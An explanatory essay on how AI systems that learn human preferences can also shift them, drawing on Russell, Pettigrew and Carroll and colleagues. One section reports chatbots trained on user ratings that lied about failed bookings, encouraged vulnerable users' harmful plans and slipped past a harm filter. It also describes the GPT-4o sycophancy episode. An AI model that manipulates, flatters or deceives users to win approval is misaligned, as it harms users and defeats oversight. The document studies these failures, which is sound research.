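# Changeable human preferences and AI systems that shift them

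## Why changing preferences are a problem for machines that learn them

People's preferences change over their lives. Someone who moved to a city for its noise at twenty may pay for quiet at fifty, and many new parents come to care more about their child than about the friendships and pastimes they used to put first. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now among the influences that change preferences. A system built to learn what people want and provide it must therefore learn preferences that keep changing, partly because of its own actions.

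A preference is what a person would rather have. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) treat it as a comparison between two alternatives, such as hiking and watching a film, and as a state of mind that guides choice. They note that decision theory, the study of rational choice, assumed for most of its history that preferences stay fixed.

AI researchers adopted much of that theory. They usually express what they want from a machine as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. The machine's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning, the machine repeatedly acts, receives a reward for what happened, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward over time. This works well for backgammon or Go, where the rules determine who won, but nobody has such rules for a good life. Value learning is the attempt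 to build machines that infer what people want from evidence such as their behavior, instead of pursuing a goal written down in advance.

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that advanced AI should learn human preferences instead of being given a fixed goal, because a capable machine will pursue a fixed goal even if it is slightly wrong, and will resist attempts to switch it off. He proposed a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and has human behavior as its ultimate source of information about them (chapter 7, p. 173). He uses "preferences" very broadly, to mean how people rank whole possible futures. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, you could say which life you would rather have, and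 that would be a preference in this sense. A choice between two pizzas is only slight evidence about such preferences.

Chapter 8 formalizes the idea as the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same setting, and the robot's job is to satisfy the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities over the reward functions the human might have and revises them as it watches the human act. The human knows the robot is watching and may act in ways that teach it.

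In the simplest form of the game, the human has one fixed set of preferences. Russell knew this was an idealization. He remarks on page 174 that nobody is born with the preferences of an adult, so preferences must change at some point.

### A target that moves when touched

Russell returns to the point in chapter 9, under the heading "Time and change" (pages 240 to 245). He argues that no sensible person today would want machines to carry out the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and that later generations may feel the same disgust at how people now treat animals. He concludes that machines should serve the current preferences of the people now alive, and keep up as those preferences shift. In an endnote on page 320, he considers people in 2019 who would rather bind machines to their own values than pander to what they see as the shallow values of 2099.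 He compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments. Because the people of 2099 have to live with the consequences, he thinks they should be able to override the earlier values "after suitable deliberation". That proviso implies that a preference does not have full authority just because it is current.

Outside influences shape many human preferences, which makes them harder for a machine to keep up with than if they changed on their own. Some preferences, such as the aversion to pain and hunger, come from biology, which has stayed fairly constant. Russell reasons that the rest must come from culture and family. He suggests that children watch what their parents and peers do, work out which preferences would explain it, and adopt them. Adults' preferences continue to change under the influence of media, governments, friends, employers and direct experience. For example, he suggests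 that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as genocidal sadists.

If any experience can change what a person prefers, so can any machine that changes a person's experience. A robot that cooks dinner each night may leave its owner with no wish to cook, or with a new interest in food, even if nobody intended either result. Russell writes on page 241 that machines "cannot help but modify human preferences". This is a problem for the principle of preference autonomy, which he takes from the economist John Harsanyi and which seems to entitle people to whatever preferences they have, without interference. A machine that followed the principle strictly would be useless. Russell tentatively suggests that machines learn which ways of changing preferences people find acceptable.

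### Finding out what one likes, and coming to like something else

People can also start choosing differently without any change in what they prefer. Russell's example is the durian, a fruit that some people like more than any other and some compare to sewage. He had avoided tasting it before the book came out, so he did not know whether he would like it. In his view, he still had a preference, which he could discover by tasting the fruit or perhaps by comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers. When Harriet, the human in his examples, tries durian and loves it, she learns more about a preference she already had, which Russell calls preference update. In preference change, a person comes to have a different preference, rather than learning more about the old one. As an extreme case, he imagines a drug or brain surgery that changes what someone prefers.

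Preference updates pose no special difficulty for value learning. On page 237, Russell points to existing algorithms that allow for a person who is unsure of her own preferences and is learning about them at the same time as the robot. The robot may even learn a preference before she does, if it can detect that she has a strong genetic disposition to hate a particular taste.

A machine that observes Harriet avoiding durian in March and buying it in June has the same data whether she discovered a liking she already had or acquired a new one. Some theorists think that people never really acquire new likings. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, explains their view through a person who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty and the train at ninety. Perhaps this person wanted physical pleasure all along, and only the body changed. Pettigrew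 doubts that this explanation works for someone who becomes a parent. It would have to identify something the person wanted throughout that made childlessness better before the child came and parenthood better afterwards. Unless someone can identify it, at least some changes in preference seem to be real.

### Earlier or later, and why change at all

Russell sees two difficulties with real changes in preferences, both on page 242. One is that a person's preferences when she makes a decision may differ from those she has during and after what follows, and it is not clear which should count. For example, he says that people's preferences about end-of-life care often change dramatically once they become seriously ill. If the illness has not dulled their minds, it is unclear whether doctors should respect the earlier preferences or the later ones. Russell also cites Ulysses, who wanted to hear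 the Sirens even though their song lured sailors to their deaths. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore anything he begged for while the song lasted.

Most readers side with the earlier Ulysses without hesitation, but many would hesitate over the patient. Pettigrew, writing about temptation, suggests that this is because people are more willing to favor the earlier preference when the change is brief and lasts only as long as the situation that caused it. They are less sure when the change is lasting and comes from a profound turn in someone's life. If he is right, neither "follow the earlier preference" nor "follow the later one" works as a general instruction to a machine.

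Russell's other difficulty is that he sees no obvious rational basis for changing a preference, as opposed to updating it. Suppose Harriet prefers A to B and knows that a certain experience would reverse this. If she has the experience, she will choose B, which she does not now want, so it is unclear why she would ever choose to have it.

Yet people do it, and some philosophers hold that they can do it rationally. In the preface to a 2018 draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes more than a decade of indecision about whether to adopt a child. In his developed version of the case, the chooser has a close group of friends, helps to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and prefers this life to a parent's, but knows that adopting would reverse that preference. The case has the same structure as Harriet's choice, with the present life as A and parenthood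 as B.

Pettigrew proposes that a person is something like a group whose members, the selves of different years, take turns in charge. In his short essay *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he writes that the present self decides for the whole group and so owes the others some consideration. Each self has a utility function, which measures how much that self values each outcome, and the present self should choose by a weighted average of these functions.

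Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's present self values the childless life at 8 and parenthood at 5. If they adopt, their later self will value parenthood at 10. If they don't, their preferences will stay the same. If the present self has weight *w* and the later self has weight 1 − *w*, adopting scores 5*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and declining scores 8, so adopting scores higher whenever *w* is below 0.4. A person who dislikes the prospect of parenthood could then rationally choose it, much as a voter can rationally vote against their own narrow interest for the sake of other people.

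This answers Russell only if one accepts that people owe something to their future selves. Another case in Pettigrew's draft doesn't need that premise. Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would lead him to do so. His present preferences already favor the change. Russell claimed only that no rational basis was *obvious*, and the philosophers answer that modest claim fairly well by showing that some choices of this kind make sense.

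They do less well on the first difficulty, because the weighted average doesn't specify *w*. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates this with one of Pettigrew's own examples. Fernando can sign an irrevocable pension plan that will give 10% of his payments to effective charities. He wants this now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that the weights add up to one, so it permits either choice. Pettigrew adds that it is reasonable, though not rationally required, to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favors the charities. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. For her, the same consideration favors locking in the portraits.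 Burri thinks one could reasonably give extra weight to the morally better preference instead, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this too. Because it permits all these weightings, the theory doesn't determine which self's preferences a machine should follow.

### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

In these cases the change is a side effect, or the person chooses it. Russell writes on page 243 that an intelligent machine might modify human preferences deliberately, to make them easier to satisfy. He had already argued that social-media algorithms do something similar when they make users more predictable.

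A machine could have reason to change people's preferences without any malice. Satisfaction is a match between what a person wants and what the person gets, so a machine can improve the match by changing either one. For example, an assistant whose user wants to write a novel could help with the novel for two years, or it could steer the user toward being content with short posts. Both would leave the user satisfied, but the steering takes less work. Instructing the assistant to serve the user's current preferences does not prevent this, because the new preferences become current as soon as the steering succeeds.

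Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, restates the worry in terms of plasticity, the tendency of preferences to change with experience. A machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings and gradually mold their preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell calls this a familiar problem in human society, where culture and propaganda mold what people want so that they comply more readily with existing power structures. The parallel is inexact because a propagandist has some further purpose, while Russell's machine aims only to satisfy preferences. But it does show why contentment is poor evidence that anyone has been well served. Engineers also can't treat plasticity simply as a defect to design around because, as Russell points out, newborn infants lack the rich preferences of adults and acquire them partly by absorbing those of the people around them.

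Asking people afterwards whether they approve does not solve the problem, because manipulation can produce sincere approval. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child, and when the officials reveal their methods, he says he is glad they used them.

### What uncertainty cannot settle

Russell relies on the machine's uncertainty to keep it deferential, and in a simple case this works. On page 198, a robot is considering whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of +10, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the robot instead explains the plan and waits, there is a 40% chance that Harriet vetoes it, for a value of 0, and a 60% chance that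 she lets it go ahead, for an average value of +30. Waiting therefore has an expected value of +18, so the robot does best to let her decide.

The calculation works because there is one unknown number and Harriet's decision is evidence about it. Suppose, though, that the stay would change what she wants from a holiday, so that she would veto it today but be glad of it next month. Her veto is good evidence of what she wants today, but not of whether today's wish should prevail over next month's.

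Better information would not solve this problem. A machine could know for certain that Fernando wants to give the money away now and will want the portraits in retirement. It would still have to either lock in the donation or leave it open. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know beforehand what a life-changing experience will be like or what they will prefer after it. Strohmaier and Messerli make a similar point in response, noting that even without this ignorance, the question of which preferences to use would remain. They also report some evidence that the ignorance is less specific to transformative experiences than Paul supposes. In a study by Mathony and Messerli, people mispredicted their future happiness at the same rate whether or not the experience was transformative. That finding bears on how well people can predict their later preferences, but it doesn't change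 how much authority those preferences have.

In the 2022 essay, Russell asks whether the machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average over time. An average needs weights, which raises the same problem as Pettigrew's *w*, and the machine's own actions may help determine which human exists in 2035. Pettigrew's draft gives another example, in which Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, the work will raise her literary standards above what the book achieves, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are, the book would have met them, and she will wish she had written it. A machine designed to please the later Cheragh could have all this information and be no closer to a decision, because each choice produces a Cheragh who would have preferred the other.

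## How training to satisfy people can reward changing them

Engineers who train a system to satisfy people have to decide which version of a person to satisfy, such as Cheragh before she writes the novel or Cheragh afterward. They often decide without noticing, through their choice of training signal. A click reflects what the person wants when she clicks, while a rating reflects what she wants once the conversation is over. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, presents a mathematical model for working out what each choice rewards.

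### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. One fixed reward function scores each step.

The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's cognitive state to the state of the world, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can therefore change both the world and the reward function the person uses to evaluate it. This makes "maximize total reward" an incomplete instruction, because the same event may receive different rewards under different reward functions, and someone has to specify which function applies at each step.

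Carroll and colleagues define a person's cognitive state to include anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs, moods and hunger. The definition is this broad because current methods of learning rewards from human feedback cannot separate these influences. A change of reward function in their model is therefore not always a change in preferences. For example, a person who has just eaten breakfast will give a second breakfast a low score, even though her tastes haven't changed.

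Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep or recover his original outlook. By Bob's original preferences, showing the content scores −100 and doing nothing scores +10. By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, showing it scores +100 and doing nothing scores −100.

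Suppose Bob's preferences at each step determine that step's score, a rule that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences, and every later exposure scores +100 because his preferences have changed. Over *H* steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100(*H* − 1), which is 100(*H* − 2), while doing nothing totals 10*H*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but constant exposure scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows with every further step.

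The result is different if Bob's original preferences, or the ones he ends up with, score the whole sequence:

| Steps | Never show the content (all three rules) | Always show it, scored by Bob's preferences at each step | Always show it, scored by his original preferences | Always show it, scored by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
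| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If Bob's original preferences score every step, showing him conspiracy content never raises the system's total score, however long it runs. The incentive to convert him therefore comes from scoring some steps by the preferences he has after conversion. But using a person's original preferences throughout is not safe in general. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn his reward function, the best-scoring policy under the same rule is to show him the content forever. If he later lost his taste for it, the best-scoring policy would be to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

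A rating given at the end is the worst of the three for Bob. Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 for the first exposure, so influencing Bob doesn't increase its total reward over one or two steps. A final rating removes that penalty because Bob gives it after his preferences have changed. He then scores his own conversion +100, so influencing him increases the reward from the first step.

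Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods roughly match these rules. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, come close to real-time reward when they learn by reinforcement from clicks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, is closer to a final rating, because people judge a response after reading it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern and adds that methods that learn from human demonstrations favor the earlier preferences those demonstrations revealed.

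Someone could defend the result by arguing that converting Bob may do him a favor, if the converted Bob really does gain 100 at every step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defense assumes the two Bobs use the same scale, so that one's +100 cancels the other's −100, and that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. The defense also assumes that the engineers have measured both scores correctly. Saying that the original Bob should have objected more strongly, in proportion to the number of steps ahead, doesn't solve the problem. If he may raise his objection to outweigh the converted Bob's enthusiasm, the converted Bob may raise his enthusiasm in return, and so on without limit.

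Other researchers had identified the incentive earlier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike discussed it in 2020 as a hidden incentive for a system to change the people it serves, and Evans and Kasirzadeh described it in 2021 as "user tampering" by recommender systems.

### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition deliberately includes side effects. For example, if engineers reward a system for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happen to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive even though changing people does not itself raise the score.

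The optimization horizon, the number of future steps that count in training, affects whether such an incentive exists. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple class of deterministic cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and one action permanently switches them from the original to the other. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch, measured by the new function, than it ever could without it, measured by the original. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will make the switch.

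This is because changing someone loses the system a limited number of points, while the gain recurs at every step. If the change loses 10,000 points and then brings in one extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after 10,000 steps. So if it plans far enough ahead, changing the person is worthwhile even when the loss is large and the gain per step is small. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same reasoning applies to him.

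The theorem describes the best possible policies, which a real training process may never find. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open empirical question whether current recommender systems learn harmful forms of long-term influence.

An obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon, as Krueger and colleagues argued. If only the current step counts, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic reward, the system leaves the original Bob alone, because that scores +10 and showing him the content scores −100. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon contains. But if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, the myopic system will keep him one, because showing him the content now scores +100.

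A myopic system can also change people who started out unaffected. In another example, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more immediate engagement, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, so engagement falls from then on. With a horizon of one step, the system shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it. It gains nothing from the disillusionment, but it doesn't count the later loss of engagement. A system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

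However, lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make some slower form of influence worthwhile, such as getting users addicted. There may be no length that avoids both. Even a single kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and possible but not worthwhile with two to five. It is the best policy with six to fifteen steps, and is no longer worthwhile from sixteen onward. An engineer who tested only horizons of three and twenty steps would miss the problem.

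### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Researchers can use language models to test whether training finds policies of this kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained it to make well-rated replies more likely, collected new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

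The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice about whether to do something risky, and political questions. In each, the researchers set up the simulated users so that a harmful reply could earn a good rating. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was giving such replies. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with political views no matter how extreme they were. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. Similar behavior emerged in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

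Not everyone in therapy would realistically reward a chatbot for endorsing a relapse, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only some users would. The background descriptions of these users implied but did not state that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied that they made their own decisions. Even when the vulnerable users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from these cues and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

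An average over all users would hide this behavior almost completely. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training.

The researchers tried two main remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter removed the lies it could detect but missed this subtler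 tactic, which also earned good ratings.

These experiments show that training on ratings can teach a model to manipulate the ratings, but not that it can lastingly change people's preferences, because the users were simulated and each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. In the therapy setting, users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the chatbot got high ratings by approving. The advice setting is closer to Russell's worry. Its users were undecided, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to go ahead. The researchers set up the simulation so that these users enjoyed the result and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much compared with one or two steps, so the prediction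 about long horizons remains largely untested.

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

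On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

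User approval also played a part in the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Testing whether users like a model is a poor way to catch one that has learned to please them. The episode confirms that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery outside a simulation. In its account, OpenAI does not address whether a few days of flattery changed what anyone wanted.

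### Do feeds make people extreme because extreme people are predictable?

Russell thinks that social media has already changed people's preferences on a much larger scale. In *Human Compatible* (pp. 8–9), he writes that algorithms that choose content to maximize clicks learn to make users' preferences more predictable, rather than show them what they already like, because predictable users can be fed items they are likely to click on. He argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, so the algorithms learn to make users more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

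The argument combines three claims that need different evidence: feeds change their users, the change makes users' clicks easier to predict, and training selected the policy *because* it has this effect. As the definition of an influence incentive shows, the third claim does not follow from the first two, because a policy may change people as a side effect of something else that earns reward.

A skeptic can grant that a sufficiently capable system would behave as Russell describes and still doubt that present ones do. Changing a person's politics is slow and uncertain, and an algorithm probably gains very little from slightly more predictable clicks next year compared with what it gains from showing people things they will click on today. Even if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people are, training might well select the same feed, because outrage attracts clicks immediately.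 In the terms of the Dynamic Reward model, the skeptic's explanation works with a horizon of one, while Russell's requires a horizon long enough for later clicks to make up for the effort of changing someone.

Recent field experiments mainly test whether feeds change their users. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of the social network X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Users who were shown more posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms felt about two points colder toward that party on a 100-point scale, and those shown fewer felt about two points warmer. This is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect people's attitudes. But because the researchers chose the order themselves, the experiment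 doesn't show why a platform's training would favor one order over another.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues, but those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. This is probably because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Such influence can outlast the system that caused it. The experiment found no significant change in party identification or in hostility between the parties, and a shift in one political direction is not the same as a shift toward the extremes.

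Neither experiment shows that the feeds made people's clicks easier to predict. A platform could check this by comparing how accurately it predicts the clicks of users on each kind of feed, at the start and again several months later. To find out why training selected a policy, it could retrain the algorithm to count only the immediate click. If the new version showed just as much extreme content, Russell's explanation would be unnecessary.

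Someone's view of a policy can also change without their preferences changing. A person may turn against a tariff after learning that it raises prices, while caring about prices as much as before. To observe the whole process, from the training objective to the changed preference, researchers have so far had to simulate the people, as Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell did for a recommender system in 2022.

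## Estimating and penalizing preference shifts before deployment

A company that changes its feed usually learns how the change affected users only afterward, if at all. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed checking beforehand. The method predicts how an undeployed recommender would shift people's preferences, compares the predicted shift with one the designers consider safe, and trains the recommender to keep the two close.

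They represent a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers, the vector *u*, and each item the user might choose as a vector *x* of the same length. Engagement is the dot product *x* · *u*, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the first number stands for cooking and the second for politics. A user with *u* = (1, 0) cares only about cooking, so a political video with *x* = (0, 1) gives an engagement of 0. If months of political videos change her preferences to (0, 1), the same video gives an engagement of 1. The video is still worth 0 by her initial preferences, but a platform that tracks only current engagement will count it as a success.

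This is a much narrower idea of preference than Russell's ranking of whole possible futures. The vector *u* is whatever explains a user's choices at one moment, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to long-term preferences.

### Inferring preferences from choices

A platform can record each slate (the list of items it offered) and what the user picked. To infer preferences from these records, the researchers have to assume a rule for how people choose. They assume that the probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by *e*^(β *x* · *u*). A higher β means that users follow their preferences more consistently. If half of a slate is cooking and half is politics, the cooking enthusiast picks cooking about 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 98% of the time when β is 4.

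The researchers then train a neural network on past slates and choices. The network uses a user's history to estimate how likely each possible set of preferences is at the next step. The choice rule uses these estimates to predict what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network to reduce prediction errors. Since the history can affect the prediction only through the estimated preferences, the network has to learn how preferences change.

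A simulation forecasts how a new recommender would affect a user's preferences. Each run starts from the user's real history. The new recommender chooses a slate, the simulation draws a choice from the network's prediction and adds it to the history as if it had happened, and the process repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each future step.

This works only if the choice rule is roughly right. A user who picks politics half the time may like both subjects equally, or may have a strong favorite and click almost at random. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat inaccurate rule, its estimates stayed close to the best achievable, but larger errors in the rule made them worse. Larger errors also made the network worse at predicting choices, which is useful because a real platform could measure how well it predicts them.

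An existing platform has already influenced its users, so a forecast that starts today includes that influence in its starting point. The researchers therefore trained more networks to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later behavior, and then to estimate what she would have preferred under a different recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

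### Safe shifts

A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate, which lets them avoid defining bad changes. They admit that this approach will penalize some harmless or even welcome changes.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" compares preference shifts against two baselines. The cruder one is the user's initial preferences, which treats any change as suspect and, used alone, would reward a system for keeping people as they are. The other is the natural preference shift, which is how the user's preferences would have changed without the system's influence. Ideally, this would be estimated by observing a user who could take in all the available content and decide for herself what to attend to. No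 such user exists, so the paper approximates the natural shift with a recommender that picks items at random.

The distance between the preferences a recommender produces and the safe ones is

*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)]

*x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, *u*ₜ represents her preferences at that step, and *u*ₜ(safe) represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. E is the expected value, and Σₜ sums over the steps. In the example, the political video adds 1 − 0 = 1 to *D*.

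The training objective is total engagement minus a multiple of *D* for each baseline. If the multiples are *a* for initial preferences and *b* for natural ones, each step scores

(1 − *a* − *b*) *x* · *u* + *a* *x* · *u*(initial) + *b* *x* · *u*(natural)

The penalty therefore amounts to a weighted sum of three evaluations of the same item: by the user as she is, as she was, and as she would have been with a random feed. The researchers weighted all three equally in their experiments. Suppose the cooking enthusiast would still have preferred cooking under a random feed. A system that converts her to politics and then shows her politics gets 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, while one that leaves her preferences alone and shows her cooking gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

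This is close to Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves, except that one of the selves here never exists. Like Pettigrew's average, the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. Carroll and colleagues present the sum as a way to hedge between imperfect definitions of value. They argue only that the weight on preference shifts should not be zero, as it is when a system maximizes engagement alone.

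*D* measures a change in preferences only through the items a user picks, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the converted user watches a video about food policy, with *x* = (0.7, 0.7), her old and new preferences both score it 0.7, so the video adds nothing to *D* even though her preferences have changed completely. *D* can also be negative if the items suit the safe preferences better than the actual ones. The researchers say that other measures could easily replace *D*.

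### A simulation with the incentive built in

Researchers can't observe a real person's true preferences to check an estimate against them, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented every preference and every item as a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and an item, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. The users' initial preferences clustered around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

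The simulated users follow a model adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, they tend to move toward preferences that they expect their future feed to satisfy, though they give nine times as much weight to their current preferences. They expect the future feed to consist mostly of whatever is most common in the present one. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences by filling the feed with one kind of item.

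The researchers also gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences. They made users choose more consistently around two points on the circle, with β peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it can increase engagement by moving people to 270°. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's conjecture about predictable users. Its results can't show whether the conjecture is true of real feeds, only whether the method detects and limits the influence when it is.

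To train and check the network, the researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using a mixture of simulated past recommenders. In half of the histories, the recommender showed an unselected mix of content 80% of the time. These histories closely resemble the random feed used as the natural baseline, so the network had plenty of relevant examples, but a commercial platform may have far fewer.

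With the random feed, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly toward 80°. Reinforcement learning without a penalty concentrated them around the opposite attractor, at 270°. A myopic recommender, which considers only the current step, had the same effect to a lesser degree. A user at 270° gives an item at 270° an engagement of 1, but the same item would score about −0.77 under preferences at 130° and −0.98 under preferences at 80°.

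The table shows the total scores. "Exact" means the researchers trained the recommender on the simulated users themselves, and "learned" means they trained it on the network's imitation of those users. Every column uses the users' true preferences except the last, which gives the sum as the network estimated it.

| Recommender | Current engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum | Estimated sum |
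|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty (exact) | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | not given |
| Myopic, penalty (exact) | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | not given |
| Long horizon, no penalty (exact) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Long horizon, penalty (exact) | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Long horizon, no penalty (learned) | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Long horizon, penalty (learned) | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

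With exact knowledge, the penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the unpenalized myopic system. That may be the fairer comparison for many platforms, since Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper that most recommenders were then myopic.

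Some of the rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 was built in, because the researchers trained the penalized system to maximize that sum and the unpenalized one to maximize only its first part. Better evidence is that users' preferences stayed closer to both baselines under the penalized system. As a side effect, the items users picked under that system suited their initial preferences better than their current ones, with average values of 6.21 and 5.28 respectively.

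The learned network was good enough to use in training. The penalized system trained with it scored 15.52, nearly as much as the one trained with exact knowledge. But the network underestimated the harm done by the two unpenalized long-horizon systems. Its estimates of their scores by natural preferences were 2.05 and 1.48, when the true scores were −1.09 and −1.83. A company relying on those estimates would have concluded that the feeds were a mildly good match for users' natural preferences, when they were actually a bad one.

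Carroll and colleagues stress that the network still ranked the penalized systems above the unpenalized ones, which is what a designer needs to choose between them. But the gaps between those two groups were very large. The true scores of the two penalized systems differed by only 0.53, and the network wrongly ranked the one trained on the network's own predictions higher. This is a reason not to use the same model both to train a system and to approve it.

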